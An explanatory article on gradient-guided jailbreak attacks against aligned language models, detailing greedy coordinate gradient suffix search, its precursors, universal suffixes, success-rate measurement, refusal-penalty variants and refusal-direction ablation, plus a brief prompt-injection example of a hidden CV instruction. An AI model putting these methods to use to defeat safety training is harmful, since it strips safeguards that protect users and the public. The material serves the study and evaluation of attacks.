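# Gradient-guided adversarial attacks on aligned language models and their need for open weights

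## Aligned models, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

A gradient-guided adversarial attack on a language model is an automated search for a prompt that makes the model produce text it would normally refuse. The attacker runs a copy of the model, computes how each part of the prompt affects the probability of the unwanted answer, changes the prompt a little and repeats. The result is usually a *suffix*, often gibberish to a reader, that the attacker adds to the end of an otherwise ordinary request. Researchers first made such attacks work reliably against chat models in 2023, drawing on a decade of work on fooling image classifiers.

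The computation needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model such as Meta's Llama. The companies behind *closed* models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights private and give users access only through a website or a programming interface. An attacker therefore cannot run the search directly on a closed model. It is less clear how much safety this provides, because there are ways around it.

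### From tokens to refusals

A language model works on tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ given the $n$ tokens before it. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is then a product:

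$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its answer, and a comma a probability of 0.9 after "Sure". The probability that the answer opens with "Sure," is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Every token in the vocabulary gets a probability above zero, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance.

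In a chatbot, the user's words are only part of what the model processes. The application adds its own instructions before them and a marker after them that opens the assistant's turn. The user controls only the text between these additions.

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions being followed well, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Zou and colleagues use *aligned* in a narrow sense, to mean that this further training discourages harmful answers, whether or not the model has good values in a richer sense.

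*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that safety training changes surprisingly little. The paper tested two small aligned models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The unaligned version of Llama 2 answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that share to 2.1% without any safety training.

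Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and unaligned models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the unaligned one would. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They argue that this happens because training rarely corrects the later tokens. People who write example answers do not write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply, and a model that always opens its answer with a refusal is never penalized for how it would have continued a harmful one.

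This suggests that attackers need to control only the first few words of the answer. However, *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. *ShallowDefend (2026)* still describes current alignment as shallow in this way, but its training method, which has the model assess a request before committing to a decision, spreads the divergence over the whole assessment.

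### Refusal as a matter of probability

If every answer has some probability, so does every refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood (2026)* makes this explicit by taking a set $S$ of stock refusals and adding up their probabilities for a given prompt $x$:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Safety training pushes this sum towards one on harmful requests, but the sum stays below one by an amount that varies from request to request.

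Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and random seeds. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of prompts. Requests for copyrighted text had by far the least consistent results, and some of the label changes came from noise in the judge.

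Repeating a harmful request unchanged can be enough to get an aligned model to answer it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. For half the requests, their stricter judge classified at least one response as a real answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and point out that failures too rare for any test to catch can still appear over billions of requests. The model already produces the unwanted answer with a small probability, so the attacker's task is to raise that probability.

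Researchers score attacks by *attack success rate*, usually the share of requests for which at least one response counts as a success. Two things hide in that definition. One is the number of tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

so an attack that works 1% of the time scores 1% on one try and about 60% on 90, as Nguyen and colleagues note, without having become any better.

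Measured success also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when an AI judge assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. On one model, many of the responses counted as successes only translated the request back into English. In the same study, the best-known method for optimising suffixes, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), scored 34%, 18% or 4% against Llama 2, depending on which of three judges was used. *Comparison requires valid measurement (2026)* suggests a particular reason for caution with suffix attacks, which is that nonsense suffixes may confuse a model into making up responses that common judges wrongly count as compliance.

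### Adversarial examples in images

The idea of computing an adversarial input, rather than devising one by hand, comes from image recognition. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each label. Its *loss* is a number that measures how badly it does on a given picture, typically the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. An attacker changes the picture to raise the loss, keeping fixed the weights that training adjusted to lower it.

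The attacker uses the *gradient* to decide how to change the image. It is a list with one number per pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased very slightly while the others stayed the same. If the number is positive, raising the value slightly increases the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the value does. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, which requires the network's weights.

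Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

In this formula $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In their example, a change invisible to the eye switches the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

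Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes matter by considering a simple unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the total shifts by 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its shifts mostly cancel. The effect therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the shifts, which the gradient supplies. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that classifiers misread adversarial pictures far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

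One big step is crude, since the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the picture. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\}$$

Clipping moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. To push the classifier toward a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss on the chosen label. Attacks on language models take this targeted form, with chosen text in place of the label.

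The iterated method is dependable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran a version of it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

### Why text is harder

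None of this carries over directly to text. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient leads to a point between tokens that no typed text can produce. The attacker can only swap one token for another, which often changes the embedding too much for the gradient to predict the effect well. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

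In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make three open models emit specified toxic words using ARCA and GBDA, the two strongest text-search methods of the time. They had full access to the weights and could choose up to 30 tokens, but, as in a real chatbot, they could not change the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Against Vicuna, the only aligned model of the three, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

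The failure of these attacks against Vicuna is almost no evidence that Vicuna is robust, because the attacks often fail even when a working prompt exists. Carlini and colleagues showed this with test cases on GPT-2, a small older model, for which brute force had already found a prompt that produced the desired output. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and only 30.6% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with.

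Some language models also accept images, which an encoder converts into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings. Carlini and colleagues ran the iterated gradient attack on the pixels of images given to four such models, aiming for an answer that began with a chosen toxic string, and succeeded every time. The models were small and the targets mostly crude insults, but the contrast with text is strong evidence that the models could produce harmful outputs and that text attacks failed for lack of a good way to search over tokens. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too, and GCG did so later that year.

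### Who attacks, and what they can measure

So far the attacker has been the user, who attempts a *jailbreak* by typing a prompt meant to get past the model's refusals. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This can work because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, from which it predicts the next token.

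People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. The US standards agency NIST (2025) blurs the distinction somewhat by also using the term "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker. In practice, the two differ in who is harmed and what the attack can look like. A jailbreaker can openly paste in gibberish, while someone planting text in another person's documents may have to hide it. Optimised suffixes can be used for either, though most of the research concerns jailbreaks.

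NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, and its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. A gradient attack on a language model needs only the weights and the code to run them, so the table below instead classifies attackers by what they can measure.

| Access | Typical case | Text of the answer | Probability of a chosen answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
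| White-box | Downloaded open-weight model | Yes | Exact | Exact |
| Grey-box | Interface that also returns some token probabilities or a loss | Yes | Partial or indirect | No |
| Black-box | Interface that returns only text | Yes | Only by asking many times and counting | No |

The fourth column matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a model begins its answer with some harmless target phrase once in a million tries, and swapping one token of the prompt would double that probability. A white-box attacker can get both probabilities by running the model once on each version of the prompt. A black-box attacker would need about a million queries to expect to see the phrase once, and several million more to tell which prompt is better. Some closed models reveal enough numbers to put an attacker in the middle row, but computing the gradient, which scores every possible swap at once, requires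 the weights.

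## How greedy coordinate gradient finds a suffix

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, builds a suffix by swapping one token at a time. At each step the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, runs the model on a few hundred of them and keeps the one that makes the wanted answer most likely. Zou and colleagues published the method in July 2023. Its parts had all appeared in earlier research, some of it unrelated to attacks, and the changes that made it work on chat models were small.

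### The token-forcing loss

The search needs a score to improve. GCG uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a *target string*, the text with which the attacker wants the answer to begin. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the full prompt, suffix included, and $x^\star$ for the $H$ tokens of the target. The *token-forcing loss* is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

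The two forms are equal because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) uses the sum. Each term depends on the probability of one target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it, even if the model would have generated different tokens. The attacker therefore doesn't need the model to generate any text, because one forward pass over the prompt with the target attached gives all $H$ probabilities.

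Suppose the target has three tokens, "Sure", a comma and "here", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105 \approx 1.02$$

which is the same as $-\ln 0.36$, since the whole target has probability 0.36. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to write the target.

The logarithm lets the attacker see progress early in the search, when the model is still very unlikely to write the target. A target with a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 13.8. A swap that doubles this probability lowers the loss by 0.69, the same amount as a swap that doubles a probability of one in ten.

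A low loss does not always mean success. At temperature 0, the model writes the target only if each target token is the most likely one at its position. A loss below 0.69 guarantees this, because the whole target then has a probability above one half, and so does every token in it. Above that level, the result depends on how the loss is spread over the tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a loss of 1.05, and the model writes all ten. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the rest are certain, the loss is lower, at 0.92, but the model refuses when a refusal token has a probability of 0.6 at the first position.

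### Why the target is an opening

An attacker can choose any target. For ordinary requests, Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a request to write a poem about rain, the target would be only "Sure, here is a poem about rain", and the model would generate the poem itself.

Optimizing a suffix to produce a whole answer has three problems. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may be much less likely than others the model could give. The attacker would also have to know the answer already, which removes most of the reason to attack. And a full answer fits only one request, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants a suffix that works on many.

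The attack targets the opening of the response on the assumption that a model that has started to agree will continue. Qi and colleagues' results on shallow alignment suggest that this assumption was reasonable for the models of that time.

In attacks through images, targeting only the first token had often been enough. With text, Zou and colleagues point out, a search that targets "Sure" alone might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would then be very likely to begin with "Sure", but it would tell a joke instead of fulfilling the original request. Repeating the request in the target makes this kind of failure less likely, though it still happens.

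The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mathcal{I}$ the set of positions that the suffix occupies. Everything else in the prompt stays fixed, including the request, the application's instructions and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### Estimating what a swap will do

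The way to get a useful gradient out of text goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a network that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them by topic. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

To find that letter, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated the effects of all possible character changes at once, using one forward pass and one backward pass. Trial and error would require running the classifier once for each possible character at each position.

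They did so by writing each character as a *one-hot vector*. For a language model, this is a list of $V$ numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vector $e_a$ for token $a$ has a 1 in place $a$ and a 0 everywhere else. A model normally turns a token into its embedding by looking up row $a$ of a large table $W$. A lookup has no gradient. But, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, multiplying $e_a$ by $W$ picks out exactly the same row, and a multiplication does have a gradient. The attacker can therefore treat the loss as a smooth function of the $V$ numbers in the one-hot vector, and backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to them:

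$$g = \nabla_{e_a} \mathcal{L} \in \mathbb{R}^{V}$$

The entry $g_b$ is the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker mixed a little of token $b$ into the input at this position. The network can process such a mixture even though no typed text could produce it.

Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ changes the one-hot vector by $e_b - e_a$, which is $-1$ in place $a$, $+1$ in place $b$ and 0 elsewhere. If the loss were a straight line between the two tokens, the new loss would be

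$$\mathcal{L}(e_b) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_a) + g^{\top}(e_b - e_a) = \mathcal{L}(e_a) + g_b - g_a$$

So the estimated change is the new token's gradient entry, $g_b$, minus the old token's, $g_a$. At a given position $g_a$ is the same for every replacement, so an attacker can rank the replacements by $g_b$ alone. An attacker who wants to lower the loss looks for the most negative entries, while Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the largest because they wanted to raise the loss on the correct topic.

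This estimate takes little computation. Let $h$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding at this position, and $w_b$ the embedding of token $b$. By the chain rule, $g_b = w_b \cdot h$, so the estimated change is $(w_b - w_a)^{\top} h$. One backward pass gives $h$, and one dot product per token in the vocabulary then gives every $g_b$. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that all these dot products take less computation than one forward pass of the models they studied.

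The loss can curve a great deal between one token's embedding and another's, so a linear estimate can badly misjudge the size of the effect of swapping tokens, and sometimes its direction.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The estimate was good enough to attack a classifier that read single characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined it with a beam search, which keeps several partly finished attacks at once and extends the best of them. They fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only mistakes it made with at least 0.9 confidence.

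Wallace and colleagues adapted the method to search for *universal triggers*, short sequences that cause the same error on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to pick the most promising tokens for each position, and chose among those by their actual loss on the batch. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also found triggers that made GPT-2 produce racist text after harmless input.

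Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) took the next step in *AutoPrompt*. They wanted to find out what language models learn before being trained for a particular task, rather than to attack them. They searched for extra tokens that would lead a model to fill in a blank correctly. On a sentiment test, RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, scored 91.4% with the prompt the search found and 85.2% with one the researchers wrote by hand.

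AutoPrompt improves one position at a time. It uses the gradient only to choose the $k$ tokens with the best estimates for that position, then runs the model on each and keeps the one that gives the highest measured probability.

GCG is AutoPrompt with one main change to the search. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call the difference "seemingly minor" but found that it had a surprisingly large effect for the same number of tests. They do not explain why. A likely reason is that at many positions no available swap helps much, and when AutoPrompt picks one of these, it uses all of that step's tests there.

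Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) cite GCG as an example of subtle changes to an existing algorithm leading to a landmark result. Their software framework for this kind of search, *TROPT*, also covers harmless uses, such as working out what prompt could have produced a given image.

Although the changes were small, nobody had broken chat models this way earlier. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because research on attacking text models had concentrated on classifiers. Changing a classifier's answer with gibberish is not very interesting, because gibberish may have no correct label. Attackers therefore had to preserve the meaning of the text, which severely restricted them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words and allowed only replacements close in meaning, they could produce just 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. An attack on an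 aligned model does not have to preserve meaning. The developer wants no added text to make the model help with a harmful request, so a nonsensical suffix that does so is a failure.

### One step of the search

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens. The search can start from any text. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the same work, Zou, Wang and colleagues describe starting from a row of exclamation marks, which has little effect on the probability of the target.

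A step begins with one forward and one backward pass, which give the one-hot gradient at all 20 positions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, roughly that of the Llama models of the time, this is a table of 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 entries, one for each possible single-token swap. (Strictly, 20 of these replace a token with itself.)

For each position, the attacker keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which gives a shortlist of 5,120 swaps. The attacker then draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then one of its 256 candidates. Running the model on each altered prompt gives its exact loss, and the prompt with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

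The search is called *greedy* because it takes the best available swap without looking ahead, and *coordinate* refers to one position in the suffix.

The exact check matters because the straight-line estimate is inexact. Suppose a prompt has a loss of 2.0 and the current token at one position has a gradient entry of 0.2. Two of the swaps drawn in this step would replace that token, one with token B and the other with token C.

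| Token at this position | Gradient entry | Estimated change in loss | Estimated new loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.2 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Token B | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Token C | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The gradient's estimate is nearly right for C but wrong for B, which slightly increases the loss. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose B, and the probability of the target would fall from 13.5% to 12.2%. GCG measures the loss for both and chooses C, which raises the probability to 24.7%.

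Errors of this sort seem to be common. Cardoso and colleagues measured them in a harmless setting, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs, drew new swaps from the top 1,024 by gradient and recorded which ones helped. Swaps near the top of the ranking were hardly more likely to help than swaps near the bottom, but they produced larger gains when they did. This supports drawing at random from a long shortlist over testing only the swaps with the best estimates. Jailbreak searches try to force a target string instead, so the exact pattern may not carry over to them.

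The savings over brute force are large. GCG tests 512 of 640,000 possible swaps in each step, or 0.08%. Since the draws are independent, a few of them coincide, and on average about 487 different swaps get a test. A full run of 500 steps takes

$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

forward passes to measure losses, plus 500 forward and backward passes for the gradients. (A "pass" here means running the model on one candidate prompt, and the hardware can process many of them side by side.) Testing every swap at every step would take 320 million passes, 1,250 times as many.

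Even so, GCG can easily miss a good swap. In a given step, each swap on the shortlist has only about a one in ten chance of being tested, and swaps outside the shortlist aren't tested at all. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. Zou and colleagues therefore used the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run when they tried the attack on other models.

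GCG's results also depend partly on luck, so one failed run is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompts, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the strongest activation known from real text. The starting text mattered too, since a prompt written by a language model led to better results than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

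### One suffix for many requests

A suffix fitted to one request may not work on another. A *universal* suffix, which works on many requests, is much more useful to an attacker. As Wallace and colleagues point out about their triggers, whoever finds one can share it with others, who need neither the model's weights nor any skill to use it.

To build one, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, each with its own affirmative opening as the target. All the requests share a single suffix $p$. The attacker adds up the gradients over the requests to make the shortlist, and adds up the losses to choose the winner:

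$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_{p_i}} \mathcal{L}_j \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the suffix, $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on request $j$, and $m$ is the number of requests in use. Zou and colleagues clip each gradient to unit length before adding them, which stops a single request with a very large gradient from dominating the shortlist.

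Suppose two requests have losses of 2.0 and 1.0, for a total of 3.0. One swap would cut the first loss to 0.5 but raise the second to 3.0, for a total of 3.5. Another would lower the losses to 1.6 and 0.8, for a total of 2.4. GCG selects the second swap because it gives the lower total, although an attacker who cared only about the first request would choose the first.

The search starts with one of the 25 requests and adds the next only when the current suffix works on every request so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all 25 from the beginning. It also saves computation, because each candidate swap needs a separate forward pass for every request in use. One step takes 512 passes with a single request and 12,800 with all 25.

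The same sums can run over several models. Wallace and colleagues had already averaged the gradients of two classifiers to find their triggers. For GCG, the models should share a tokenizer, so that a given entry in each gradient refers to the same token. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model based on Llama, share one. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be meaningfully summed across models, because each model has its own embeddings. Zou and colleagues optimised over several open models at once to produce the suffixes that they then tried, with some success, on ChatGPT and other closed models.

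An attacker may not always need this larger procedure. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix from ordinary GCG, optimised for one request on one model, can be universal. If so, the larger procedure may mainly find universal suffixes more reliably.

Most of what GCG produces looks like noise, but Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some suffixes read like garbled instructions to restate the request after the word "Sure", which gives some hint of how universal suffixes work. GCG does not select for readable text. Zou and colleagues report, anecdotally, that such fragments were more common when they optimised over several requests and models.

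### What the 2023 experiments found

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench, a benchmark they built from 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The strings average 16 tokens, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. For a request, it succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares GCG with three older methods, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt ran the same number of tests per step as GCG. GBDA and PEZ optimise continuous quantities and convert the result into tokens. The table gives the percentage of successes for each method.

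| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests, one suffix each | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
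| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The exact-string results are the firmest because the output either matches the target or does not, so nobody has to judge it. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, against 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. (One passage of the paper gives 55% for Llama 2.) These runs differ from a jailbreak because the user's message contained only the optimised tokens, with no request. The results show how precisely an attacker with the weights can control what a model writes, but not how much help the attacker could get from it.

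For harmful requests, GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt, an older search method, depends on the model under attack. On Vicuna, which is weakly defended, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG, succeeding on 95% of single requests against GCG's 99%, and both succeeded on 98% of held-out requests. On Llama 2, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of held-out requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

On Llama 2, a universal suffix worked on 84% of requests that were not used to build it, while suffixes built for a single request worked 56% of the time. This is odd, because one would expect a suffix built for a specific request to do better.

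The two figures may differ partly because they measure different things. The 56% comes from 100 separate searches, including the unlucky ones. The 84% comes from one suffix found in a single search, and another run might have scored much higher or lower. Optimising over many requests may also steer the search away from quirks of one request and towards suffixes that weaken refusals in general. However, AutoPrompt scored 45% on single requests and 35% on held-out ones, so optimising over many requests does not help every method.

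The figures for requests also depend on a fairly generous definition of success. Later tests by Nguyen and colleagues showed that GCG's score against Llama 2 can fall sharply under a stricter judge. The comparison between methods in the 2023 table is probably more reliable than the percentages.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent, mixed results for the original algorithm on AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack.

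I would hesitate to draw that conclusion from three models, which also differ in developer and training. Tan and colleagues also used a much smaller search, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps. That is 20,000 tests per run, less than a twelfth of the 2023 total, so the 4.0% may be due as much to the search as to the model.

Success rates in the results of Ciosek and colleagues do not follow model size either. On requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, GCG succeeded 49.4% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 17.2% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 5.0% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the newest of the three. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for that order. Ciosek and colleagues also tried suffixes of random tokens, with no search. These succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 8.1% on Llama 2, where the rate was almost half of GCG's.

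Universal suffixes have had similarly uneven results on newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised one suffix per model over 25 requests and scored the answers for harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated grader. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the suffix worked about as well on new requests as on the training requests, with average scores of 0.281 and 0.286. On two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the scores on the training requests were below 0.05. Those models did comply, but they wrote about something other than the request, such as fitness tips or Marvel characters.

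## Later changes to the objective and the search

Most attacks published since GCG keep its outline and change one part. Some replace the loss, because a suffix can make the target string very likely and still produce nothing useful. Others keep the loss and try to minimise it better, either by choosing token swaps more carefully or by working with continuous numbers instead of tokens. In 2026, researchers also had AI agents try to improve these algorithms.

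### Low loss, useless answer

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which a GCG suffix gives the target opening a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. The model writes the opening but then completes the answer harmlessly. In an example from Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, the model writes the whole affirmative sentence and refuses in the next one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, describe answers that only look compliant, such as code containing a function with a dangerous name that does something safe.

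The token-forcing loss doesn't measure any of this, because it covers only the target's tokens. Once the target is nearly certain, the loss is close to zero whatever the model writes next, and the search has almost nothing left to improve.

One remedy is a target that is harder for the model to back out of. Jia and colleagues' attack, I-GCG, lengthens the affirmative opening so that the model also describes its own answer as harmful before giving it. They combine this with a faster search because a longer and stranger opening takes more work to force. Xu and colleagues object that safety training discourages exactly this kind of output, so the target may lower the success rate. In their own tests, however, I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests against all three models they tried.

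Xu and colleagues instead add a penalty for refusing after the target. Let $x$ be the prompt with its suffix, $x^\star$ the target and $r$ a refusal that the model has already given to the same request. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(x^\star \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, x^\star)$$

The first term is the ordinary token-forcing loss. The second term grows as the refusal becomes more likely to come after the target, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

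Suppose suffix A gives the target a probability of 0.5, and the refusal then follows with probability 0.4. For suffix B, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05. GCG selects A because its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.92 for B. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, A's loss is 0.51 and B's is 0.32, so the search selects B. B is the better choice because it produces the target without the refusal 38% of the time, compared with 30% for A.

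The attack first penalises the stock refusal. Once the model's answer starts with something close to the target, the attack instead penalises whatever the model has just written after that opening, which pushes the search away from answers that only look compliant. If the model refuses again for several steps in a row, the attack returns to the first loss.

On Llama 2, this attack succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests, while GCG succeeded on 54%. I-GCG also reached 100%, so the benchmark is too easy to show which of the two newer objectives is better.

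### Aiming at the model's internal state

Another approach targets the computation inside the model that leads to a refusal, rather than the text of the answer. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged these activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". When they removed the component along this direction from the activations of open chat models, the models stopped refusing.

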